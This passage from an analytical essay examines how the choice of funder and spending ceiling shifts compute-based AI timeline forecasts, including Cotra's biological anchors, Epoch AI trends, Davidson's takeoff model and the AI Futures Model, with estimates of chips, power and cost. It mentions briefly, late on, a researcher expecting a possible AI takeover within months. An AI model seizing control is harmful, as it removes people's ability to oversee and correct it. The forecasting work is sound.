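Their second estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI hardware then in the United States at about $99 billion after depreciation, and extrapolated Nvidia's revenue to get another $230 billion of hardware a year. The total is equivalent to 27 million H100s, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. At the 40% utilisation assumed in their first calculation, the total would be 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The difference hardly affects their conclusion that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of trend. Such a run would have used 500 times as much computation as Grok 3, the largest model at the time.

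The project's budget of $244 billion a year is based on NASA's peak share of GDP during Apollo, and the $230 billion a year is what US companies were already on course to spend. Because the two amounts are nearly equal, the project gets its chips by replacing the companies as the buyer. If the companies kept buying too, demand would nearly double and the project would face a price rise similar to the one the funder faced in the example above. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave out "substantial price effects from increased compute demand".

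They also mention two obstacles that money does little to remove. Scaling up a thousandfold requires a series of smaller runs to find out what breaks, and these take time no matter how many chips the project owns. A war over Taiwan might persuade a government to start such a project, but it would also cut off most of the chips.

Since then supply has grown faster than Berg and Ho projected. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which implies about 14 million H100 equivalents there at the end of 2025. With 2.6-fold annual growth, the American total would have passed 27 million around September 2026, more than a year ahead of their projection. The difference is partly because Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's capacity, and if its American share is the same, its chips alone would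 pass 27 million there in early 2027.

The project's budget has also shrunk relative to worldwide AI capital expenditure, which is approaching $1 trillion a year, four times what the project would invest. In mid-2025, a government spending at NASA's peak rate could have bought roughly everything that American companies were going to buy, but now it would be one of several large customers.

The head start looks a little shorter too. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year (range four to six). Starting from Grok 4, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029 at fivefold growth, or in late 2029 at fourfold growth. A run of that size at the end of 2027 would therefore be 15 months to two years ahead of trend.

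### Power for 27 million chips

Berg and Ho calculate that their 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than the 5.7 GW that New York City uses on average. They point out that developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and that the government could speed up the work by using the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. The power plants would cost around $8 billion, which is very little compared with the cost of the chips.

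The 7.4 GW figure is probably too low. Berg and Ho multiply power by the 40% utilisation they apply to arithmetic, but a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws most of its rated power, because it spends much of the remaining time moving data. Without that factor, the requirement is 18.5 GW. Estimates based on data centres now being built give a similar range. 27 million H100 equivalents would need 23 GW at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, or 12 GW at the ratio planned for Meta's Hyperion site, which should have newer chips.

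No single site comes close to the scale that Berg and Ho thought a national project could reach. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest site in November 2026 as the 1.04 GW data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW in 2028. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have the most computing power in January 2028, equivalent to 3.7 million H100s. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, Hyperion could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, an eighth of what they thought a national project could do. A national project would therefore have to link many sites, and it would mostly use power that companies had already connected to their data centres.

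### Taking over chips that already exist

Consolidation means running one project on chips that several organisations now use. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's computation by 4 to 5, equal to about a year of growth. It needs no new factories or power stations, so it avoids most of the problems with buying chips.

We can recalculate the multiple from Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each leading developer used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the most, 1.74 million H100 equivalents, and the top five developers together used 6.1 million. For the table, we assume that 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide, 72% of them in the United States, and convert each multiple into the time needed to reach it at fivefold growth a year.

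| Who consolidates | H100 equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Growth gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, using every chip it owns | 4.0 million | 2.3 | 6 months |
| The five leading developers | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 9 months |
| The US government, using every chip in the country | 11.5 million | 6.6 | 14 months |
| Every country together | 16.0 million | 9.2 | 17 months |

Berg and Ho's multiple lies between those for the five developers and the US government. The largest training runs grow so quickly that the differences between funders amount to fairly little time. Alphabet could gain six months by redirecting to training the chips it rents to customers and uses for other products. A government that seized every AI chip in the country would gain only eight months more.

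These gains happen once. After consolidation, the project can grow only as fast as the supply of new chips, and it may grow more slowly, because revenue from the chips it took over had funded the purchase of new ones. The gain will also shrink if a few companies come to dominate the market. If the leading developer already had 40% of the world's compute, taking over the rest would multiply its capacity by only 2.5.

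### Limits that apply to every funder

Berg and Ho's trend comes from an August 2024 study in which Epoch AI asked whether the computation in the largest runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that pace the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI concluded was likely to be feasible. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
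|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. Latency is the delay as signals pass between chips and through the successive steps of each model update.

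The funder matters most for chips and for power across linked data centers. Epoch AI assumed that one company could get only 10–40% of the supply, with competitors getting the rest. A government that took the whole supply could therefore raise those limits by a factor of 2.5 to 10. It could raise the chip limit further by taking over TSMC capacity that serves other customers. Epoch AI calculates that if TSMC had devoted all its most advanced production lines to AI chips from 2024 until 2030, the limit would be 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, although packaging and memory production would have to expand to match.

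Money can buy more electricity, but it has to be ordered years ahead. For a funder in a hurry, permits and transformers matter more than the price of electricity. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but recently it has taken about five years to connect a new plant to the American grid and about ten to build a long transmission line. Epoch AI estimates that building and running enough power stations would cost around 40% as much as the chips by 2030, and thinks a funder could expand supply rapidly within three to five years of deciding to.

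Data and latency depend much less on the budget. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, or perhaps 3,000 trillion including private data. Under the scaling rule that Epoch AI uses, developers increase model size along with data, so six times as much data supports a run 36 times as large. A state might be able to compel access to private data where a company could not. The speed of light sets a minimum latency that no funder can reduce. In a network linked by 11,000 kilometres of optical fibre, each update to the model takes at least 110 milliseconds of communication, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each update, Epoch AI estimates that the largest run would be about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so latency would matter only for runs hundreds of times larger than the 2030 trend.

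The supply estimates already look cautious. Epoch AI's median estimate was that 100 million H100 equivalents would be available for one developer's training run. If that developer trains on a fifth of the world's chips, the global total must reach 500 million, which would take growth of 1.9-fold a year from 2025 to the end of 2030. The latest growth rate is 2.6-fold. For power, the study's central estimate was that the best-supplied American developer could gather about 8 GW across its sites by 2030. OpenAI's internal forecast is for more than 10 GW in 2027, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports a financing partnership meant to enable more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Some of these plans will slip, but private money seems to be raising the limits faster than Epoch AI expected.

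Putting all that capacity in one place is harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates to a single machine in 2030 with two million chips and $200 billion of hardware. It would need 9 GW of power, about four times as much as the largest site now planned. If the hardware lasted four years, a training run that occupied the whole machine for a year would use up only $50 billion worth of it. A funder spending Cotra's 1% of GDP would need at least six such machines and would have to run them together as a single machine.

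### Whether a state would pay less

A government might also lower the price of computation by forcing Nvidia to sell chips at close to what they cost to make. The H100 has sold for about $33,000. If it cost only $1,500 to make, as a comparison with a gaming card whose main chip is of similar size might suggest, a state buying at cost would get 22 times as much computation for its money.

But Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up only 13–14% of AI chip designers' component spending in late 2025, while memory made up 63%. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, puts spending on memory at about $32 billion in 2025. If memory averaged 60% of the total that year, all the components cost about $53 billion. Buyers spent about $111 billion on AI chips in the second half of the year. If they spent two-thirds as much in the first half, the total was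 $185 billion, or 3.5 times the cost of the components. That implies an industry-wide margin of about 71%. Nvidia's margin is probably somewhat higher, since Google and Amazon buy chips of their own design at lower markups.

A second estimate comes from Google's TPU v6e, which delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's figures for late 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the price used for Google's chips is what Google pays its suppliers, so it includes the suppliers' profit but no markup by the designer. Google therefore already gets much of the discount that a state would have to obtain by force.

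Cutting chip prices lowers the total cost of a data centre by a smaller proportion, because chips are only part of that cost. Chips sold in late 2025 cost about $13,300 per H100 equivalent, or about 42% of Colossus 2's total cost for the same capacity. Cutting their price by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 would lower the total by 25–30%, so the same budget would buy 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computation, about the same gain as chips make in an ordinary year. The gain would be larger if the state could also force down the price of servers and networking equipment, but even the same discount on everything would buy at most 3.5 times as much computation, far less than 22 times.

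A low price also doesn't increase the number of chips. While supply is short, it mainly moves money from Nvidia's shareholders to the project, and it may slow the next expansion of supply by making that expansion less profitable.

Priority over other buyers is worth much more. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That is 1.7 times what OpenAI was using at the time. A government that claimed two such quarters of output would have nearly as much computing power as the five leading developers combined, even if it paid full price. The United States has used this kind of authority before, for the Manhattan Project and during the COVID pandemic. Its reach is limited here because Washington can tell Nvidia whom to supply but has no such authority over TSMC in Taiwan or the memory makers in South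 Korea.

China's government, by contrast, has plenty of authority over its own chipmakers, but they make too few chips. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100 equivalents in the same quarter. One percent of China's GDP, around $200 billion, would pay for about 6.3 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2's cost, which Huawei would need 12 years to ship at that rate.

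## How later forecasts set the ceiling

Few later forecasters kept Cotra's fixed ceiling of 1% of GDP. Some extrapolated past growth in computation or cost and assumed it would eventually slow. Others made investment depend on AI revenue, so the ceiling rises as the technology improves. In the newest forecasts, the decisive advances come within a year or two, long before spending could reach Cotra's ceiling.

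### Extending a trend

In 2022 Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replaced Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending with a single trend in training computation. The computation used in notable training runs had doubled every six months since about 2010. Before that it had doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-run rate at which chips improve. The researchers expected growth to fall back towards the slower rate once budgets could no longer grow faster than the economy.

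The date of that reversion takes the place of a spending ceiling. They estimated it by repeating Carey's calculation, with newer data, of how long the fast trend could last.

| Time for computation to become ten times cheaper | Fast trend lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
| 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

The assumed funder is hard to identify in this version. Carey set separate spending limits for a government and a company, but here any such limit appears only as a number of years.

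Growth slows gradually. In year *t*, with a reversion date of *r*, the growth rate is

fast rate^w × slow rate^(1 − w), where w = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (r − 2022)²)).

The three describe *w* as one half at the reversion date, but the formula gives 0.61. The fast trend therefore stays influential about 18% longer than they intended. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about the date.

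On the median path, the largest training run passes the lowest of Cotra's biological anchors in August 2030, the median anchor (2.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP) in August 2046 and the highest in May 2072. The 95% range for passing the median anchor runs from June 2039 to July 2060. None of these dates accounts for improvements in algorithms.

Pricing the path at Cotra's default rates shows how much money it assumes.

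| Date | Largest run (FLOP) | Cost at Cotra's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ | $0.2 billion |
| 2030 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | $29 billion |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10³² | $10 trillion |
| August 2046 | 2.3 × 10³⁴ | $140 trillion |

The last figure is more than the whole world will produce in 2026. If computation became ten times cheaper every four years, the 2046 run would cost about $230 billion, but that scenario has a 5% weight. No funder could pay for the median path at Cotra's prices, so the August 2046 date does not forecast when a funder could afford the run. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called their results projections, not predictions, and warned that growth could become much slower once budgets grew only as fast as the economy.

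The projection has been too low so far. Its range for 2025 was 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶.

In 2023 Ben Cottier, also at Epoch AI, extrapolated the cost of training runs to estimate when it would pass $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. Cottier treated this figure as a threshold for global investment in AI but did not cap spending there. The estimated date depends heavily on which systems are used to fit the trend. Across 124 notable systems, costs had grown about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, starting from the estimated $3.27 million cost of Google's language model Minerva, costs would reach $233 billion in 2032 (90% range 2031–2036). Among the largest systems, costs had grown only 1.6-fold a year. Cottier's best guess used this slower rate and a starting cost of $380 million in 2025, which gave 2040 (2033–2062).

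The starting cost was a good guess, since GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, but the growth rate was too low. If the largest run of 2026 costs $2–4.5 billion and costs keep rising 2.5-fold a year, they will pass 1% of today's US GDP in 2031 or 2032. The simple extrapolation gave the same date, but Cottier had adjusted it because such fast growth seemed unlikely to last. The growth may still not last, because costs would have to rise another 70- to 160-fold, and the money would have to come from funders who have never paid for anything similar.

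### Letting investment follow the returns

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff links spending to what AI can do. Spending grows at its existing rate until what Davidson calls "wake-up", when investors and governments realise that AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. In the model this happens once AI can perform about 6% of economic tasks, or 20% of the tasks in AI research. After that, Davidson expects investment to grow as fast as it can until it reaches trillions of dollars a year.

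Davidson expresses spending on the largest run as a product of shares:

gross world product × share spent on computing chips × share of those chips used for the run.

With the original settings, world product grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19%, and the share of the world's computing used for the largest run by about 55%, so spending on that run grows 1.9-fold a year. But the run's share of computing cannot exceed 10%. It reaches that limit around 2029, and growth in the run's computation then drops to about 25% a year.

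Davidson limits a training run to a share of the world's spending on computing, which is itself a share of gross world product. For one run to reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, or $326 billion, within that limit, the world would have to spend about $3.3 trillion a year on computing, or 2.5% of gross world product. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, so it would have to more than triple before Cotra's ceiling could fit within Davidson's limits.

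The 10% cap also implies a funder about the size of a leading AI developer. OpenAI was using about 11% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a leading developer could reach the cap by putting all its computers into one run. A government that took over every AI chip in the United States would have about 72%, so a user of the model would have to raise the cap several-fold to represent a state.

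Extra spending after wake-up has little effect on when takeoff comes. When John Crox, who revised the model in 2025, raised the growth of chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, takeoff came only about four months sooner, because by then AI is doing much of the research and better algorithms supply most of the growth. The original model gives a date of around 2040 for AI that can perform all economic tasks. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Davidson's median as 2043.

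Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) goes further and derives investment from expected returns. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed it, thought it did a better job of representing how AI automation generates money and how investors put that money into more chip factories. Greenblatt was less satisfied with its treatment of AI research, finding it unclear how the model handles diminishing returns as software approaches its limits, or AI systems that become better researchers as they get more computation. GATE is a tool for exploring scenarios, so the arrival date it produces depends on the user's settings.

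A model of this kind needs no fixed ceiling, but the modeler still has to decide whose returns count. In the earlier example of an AI system that raises world growth from 3% to 30%, a developer that captured 5% of the first year's gain could justify a project of about $280 billion. An investor who counted the entire gain could justify $5.6 trillion. GATE treats investment at the level of the whole economy, so its implied funder is closer to a very far-sighted government than to a company. A company that shared the model's assumptions about what AI could do would still spend less, because it would capture only part of the gain.

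Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expected AI revenue to attract huge investment. The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* projected a trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030, with the power of the largest cluster growing from 1 gigawatt in 2026 to 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. The 2026 figure was very close, since the largest data centre in November 2026 has 1.04 gigawatts. The 2028 figure looks too high for a single site, because the largest one planned for that year has 2.26 gigawatts.

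Aschenbrenner expected companies to start this expansion and the US government to take charge of the most advanced work by around 2027 or 2028. Cotra's ceiling applies to the price of one training run, so it is not directly comparable with the trillion-dollar price of the equipment. If the equipment lasted four years, a three-month run would use up about $63 billion of its value, or 0.2% of US GDP. Even a year-long run would use up only $250 billion. Aschenbrenner also thought AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, so that date does not depend on anyone finishing the cluster.

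### Following one company's computers

Crox's revision of Davidson's model accounts for affordability by building in a slowdown in the growth of training computation. Crox thought training computation could keep growing four- to fivefold a year only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres to train its next model and about as much again to serve it to customers. Crox considered spending that much unlikely unless AI already seemed very close to matching people. The central scenario therefore reduces growth from fourfold a year to threefold by 2027 and 2.5-fold by 2030. The conservative scenario reduces it to 1.5-fold by the early 2030s, while the aggressive one assumes no slowdown.

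This is arguably more realistic than a ceiling that has no effect until the year it binds, because lenders and shareholders usually become reluctant gradually. But the rates are rough, as Crox acknowledged, and companies have so far been less cautious than the central scenario assumed. In that scenario, the best models of 2027 were trained in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build, whereas Colossus 2 alone will cost $58 billion when complete.

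The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, takes a similar approach in its AI Futures Model, first published in December 2025. The model projects a leading AI company's compute and number of researchers, with growth in both slowing over time. In a reply to a reader, the project explained that this slowdown gives the forecast a long tail of late dates. If AI has not arrived while resources are growing quickly, each later year adds less progress, so the remaining uncertainty is spread over more years.

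The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple way to estimate its date from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

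months remaining = log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)) × doubling time in months.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028. The formula has no term for money. It assumes companies will keep supplying whatever computation the recent trend required.

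The full model also contains a revenue forecast. Lifland and colleagues use a company's revenue to judge how capable its AI is, then estimate what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. The company's computing budget does not depend on that revenue. Brendan Halstead noted that the input data on computation had not changed since December 2025, and that Halstead's own expectations for AI capital expenditure had risen since then.

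### Choosing a funder

To model a different funder in these forecasts, a user has to decide how that funder would change the input that limits spending, because none of them has a simple option for choosing between a company, a government and a consortium.

| Forecast | What limits spending | Implied funder | Input to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1% of the largest country's GDP | A state, or a group as rich as one | The percentage or the economy |
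| Epoch AI, 2022 | Return to a slower trend | Not specified | Weights on the three scenarios |
| Cottier, 2023 | Growth rate of past costs | Mostly the companies that paid them | Starting cost and growth rate |
| Davidson, 2023 | Share of world output spent on chips, and 10% of computing for one run | A leading developer | Either share |
| GATE, 2025 | Expected returns | The economy as a whole | The returns that investors expect |
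| AI Futures Model, 2025–26 | Slowing growth in computation | A leading AI company | The company's computation |

Cotra's spreadsheet is still the easiest to adapt, because its ceiling is a single number with an obvious meaning. Davidson's model is better for modeling a government that takes over chips, because the training run's share of the world's computing is a separate input. The August version of the AI Futures Model explicitly simulates the leading company's training run. Its authors use this to study a slowdown by estimating the effect of policies that reduce the computation available, but it could also represent a funder with a smaller budget.

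### How the 2020 inputs fared

Cotra's own 2022 update raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, with 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The largest reason was a change in the capabilities Cotra thought a transformative model would need, not a change in expected spending. Cotra had previously imagined that the model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could quickly develop the remaining capabilities.

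Cotra also found that the 2020 estimate of FLOP per dollar was too low by a factor of about 9 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). Correcting it made as much extra computation affordable as raising the spending ceiling from 1% to 9% of GDP would have.

The update also shows how a spending limit affects probabilities. On Cotra's new numbers, the probability of transformative AI rises by nearly 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by 1 point a year in the 2040s. When a reader questioned this drop, Cotra replied that companies could raise spending quickly while it was still low, but that by the 2040s or 2050s they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find further increases difficult. Cotra expected spending growth to slow well before spending reached 1% of GDP. Cotra also saw roughly a 15% chance that training a transformative model would cost less than $10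 billion, and a similar chance that the developer would be worth less than 2% as much as the biggest technology companies.

Cotra's doubts in 2022 about a $1 billion run by 2025 proved mostly unnecessary, since the largest run of 2025 probably cost about that much. Cotra's growth rate forecasts were less accurate. The table shows each rate as a yearly multiple. Cotra's figures are the spreadsheet's defaults, and the outcomes come from the trends in Crox's revision and Alexander's retrospective.

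| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson, 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 | 1.9 | about 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | slow growth | 1.35–1.6 |
| Algorithmic gain | 1.4 | 1.2–1.3 | about 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.6 | 2.5 | 10.7–12 |

Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. That seems to be a mistake, because 3.6 is also Alexander's figure for the actual growth in computation before algorithmic gains. The forecasters' error was larger than Alexander's figure implies, because growth was more than four times what either of them assumed.

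Alexander traces the algorithmic error to a single study. OpenAI researchers had found that the computation needed to match the image classifier AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between 2 and 3.5 years because she thought researchers could optimise for a narrow benchmark more easily than for a transformative model that nobody had built. She warned readers that she had studied algorithmic progress less than any other input. Later research showed that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Even without Cotra's adjustment, a 16-month halving time means a gain of only 1.7-fold a year, so most of the error came from the evidence available in 2020.

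Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. Readers can check this in Cotra's spreadsheet by replacing one growth rate at a time while keeping the median anchor of 2.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the 1% ceiling and the other defaults.

| Correction | Run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | late 2043 |
| Spending grows 2.5-fold a year | late 2043 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2035 |
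| Both | late 2033 |

Correcting only the spending rate doesn't change the date when the run becomes affordable. Spending reaches the ceiling in 2031 instead of 2042, but the run still costs more than the ceiling until prices fall and algorithms improve enough. The algorithmic correction brings the date forward by eight years, so Alexander is right about which error mattered most.

The 2020 forecast also understated the uncertainty about spending. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that the forecast used only one spending path, so uncertainty about the path did not affect the final dates. Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the research group Apollo Research, made the same criticism of the inputs for prices and algorithms. According to Alexander, the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. Wider ranges for spending, prices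 and algorithms would probably have given early dates more weight.

Alexander reports that Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model. Crox's breakdown shows that faster growth explains only about half of the change.

| Change to Davidson's model | AI can perform all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in computation and algorithms | late 2034 |
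| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox estimated that the best systems of 2024 could already perform 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Working forward from the 2024 systems on that assumption, Crox calculated a new requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms, down from 10³⁶. After allowing for slower growth and a range of scenarios, Crox got an average date of 2030. The lower requirement is much less certain than the growth rates, because the 2.5% figure is a judgement based on little direct measurement. If the 2024 systems can do less than Crox thought, the date moves later, towards 2034, even if funders will pay the same amount.

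### Forecasts in late 2026

In February 2026 Alexander put the range of mainstream opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. The AI Futures Project has since moved towards the early end. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts slightly, while judging that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, compared with the model's 70%.

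A larger change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

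These are the most detailed of the newest forecasts, but they depend heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions to METR's findings. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

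An AI that can replace researchers would not yet be transformative in Cotra's original sense, because the economy would still need time to change. But if such an AI arrives in 2027, the 1% ceiling barely affects the date. At the recent growth rate, the largest training run of 2027 will cost about $5–11 billion, which is no more than about 3% of the ceiling and which several companies could pay. The assumed funder becomes important if the forecast is wrong and progress still depends on ever-larger runs into the 2030s.

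For its dates, the AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update thought such an assumption might omit the most important influence on the date, because governments can control chip factories fairly easily and regulation could conceivably delay AI by 20 years. A government can lower the limit on a training run as well as raise it, and lowering it costs far less than 1% of GDP.

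## How far the arrival date moves under each funder

On Cotra's 2020 assumptions, a funder that can spend a tenth as much as another will be able to afford a transformative training run at most 3.5 to 4.6 years later. At recent growth rates the gap is about 1.7 years, and if the run is cheap enough there is no gap. The delays are this short because a funder that can't yet afford the run can wait for computation to get cheaper. They would be much longer if prices and algorithms stopped improving.

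### From a ceiling to a date

Suppose two funders follow the same spending path, but one has a lower ceiling. Four growth rates matter, all in doublings per year:

- *s*, the growth of spending before it reaches a ceiling
- *g*, the growth of the ceilings, which rise with GDP
- *p*, the growth in FLOP per dollar
- *a*, the growth in algorithmic gain

Both funders can afford the same training runs until the poorer one reaches its spending ceiling. If one of those runs is large enough to meet the forecast's compute requirement, the choice of funder doesn't change the arrival date.

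Once both have reached their ceilings, the ratio between their budgets stays fixed, and effective compute grows by *p* + *a* + *g* doublings a year for each of them. The poorer funder is behind by the number of doublings between the two ceilings, so it reaches any given level of effective compute later by

maximum delay = log₂(higher ceiling ÷ lower ceiling) ÷ (*p* + *a* + *g*).

Between the two binding dates, the richer funder's spending is still growing at its old rate, while the poorer funder's grows only with GDP. The gap between them widens by *s* − *g* doublings each year. If the richer funder can afford the run *n* years after the lower ceiling starts to bind, then

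delay = *n* × (*s* − *g*) ÷ (*p* + *a* + *g*).

The gap between the two funders' arrival dates starts at zero and reaches its maximum when the higher ceiling binds. The growth rate of spending affects how soon that happens but not the size of the maximum, because a funder with a tenth of the money has to wait until the run costs a tenth as much relative to its budget.

### The 2020 inputs

In Cotra's template, *s* is 0.50, *g* is 0.04, *p* is 0.40 and *a* is 0.50. Epoch AI's figure for 1% of US GDP in 2021 was $233 billion, which becomes $262 billion in 2025 at 3% growth. Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025, so it reaches the ceiling after

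log₂(262) ÷ (0.50 − 0.043) ≈ 17.6 years,

in the middle of 2042. A ceiling of 0.1% of GDP binds after 10.3 years, in 2035.

These ceilings bind more than seven years apart, but the arrival dates differ by much less. Once both ceilings bind, effective compute doubles 0.94 times a year. A tenfold difference between ceilings is 3.3 doublings, so it delays arrival by at most 3.5 years. Cotra's report also includes a slower rate of algorithmic progress, with the requirement for the lowest anchor halving only every 3.5 years. At that rate, effective compute doubles 0.73 times a year after the ceilings bind, and the maximum delay is 4.6 years. For a fourfold difference, the maximum delays are 2.1 and 2.7 years.

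The table applies the rule to three requirements. The early and late requirements are Cotra's medians for the neural-network anchors with the shortest and longest learning episodes, and the middle one is her overall median. The state's ceiling is Cotra's 1% of GDP, and the consortium's is 4%, or about 1% of gross world product. The company appears twice, with ceilings of 0.3% and 0.1% of GDP. The first is close to the central estimate of what one company could spend today, and the second is based on the ratio of company to government spending in Carey's 2018 limits. Dates are in decimal years, so 2043.8 is October 2043.

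| Funder and ceiling | Ceiling binds | Early: 10³¹ FLOP | Middle: 2.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | Late: 10³⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, 0.1% of GDP | 2035.3 | 2035.5 | 2047.3 | 2060.2 |
| Company, 0.3% | 2038.8 | 2035.4 | 2045.7 | 2058.5 |
| State, 1% | 2042.6 | 2035.4 | 2043.8 | 2056.6 |
| Consortium, 4% | 2046.9 | 2035.4 | 2043.4 | 2054.5 |

For the early requirement, the funder hardly changes the arrival date. The company with the lowest ceiling reaches that ceiling about two months before it can afford the run, which delays the run by about three weeks. For the middle requirement, that company arrives the full 3.5 years after the state, while the consortium gains only five months because it can afford the run well before reaching its own ceiling. The consortium gets its full advantage of 2.1 years only if the requirement is very large.

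The middle column is the most important. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor with learning episodes of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

Averaging over the six anchors gives a similar result. With each anchor at its median and Cotra's weights, lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.1% delays the run by about 2.5 years. This average leaves out the 10% chance that every anchor is too low.

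Once spending reaches its ceiling, cutting the budget by a factor of ten delays the arrival date exactly as much as raising the compute requirement by a factor of ten. The distribution of requirements spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, whereas the lowest and highest ceilings in the table differ by a factor of 40. If the funder is a state, moving from the early to the late requirement changes the date by 21 years, while moving from the poorest funder to the richest under the late requirement changes it by less than six.

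If a state's actual spending ceiling is no higher than a rich company's, as the Manhattan and Apollo budgets suggest it might be, then assuming a company is the funder instead of a state does not delay the forecast arrival date.

### Why the world-product ceiling gains two years instead of four to six

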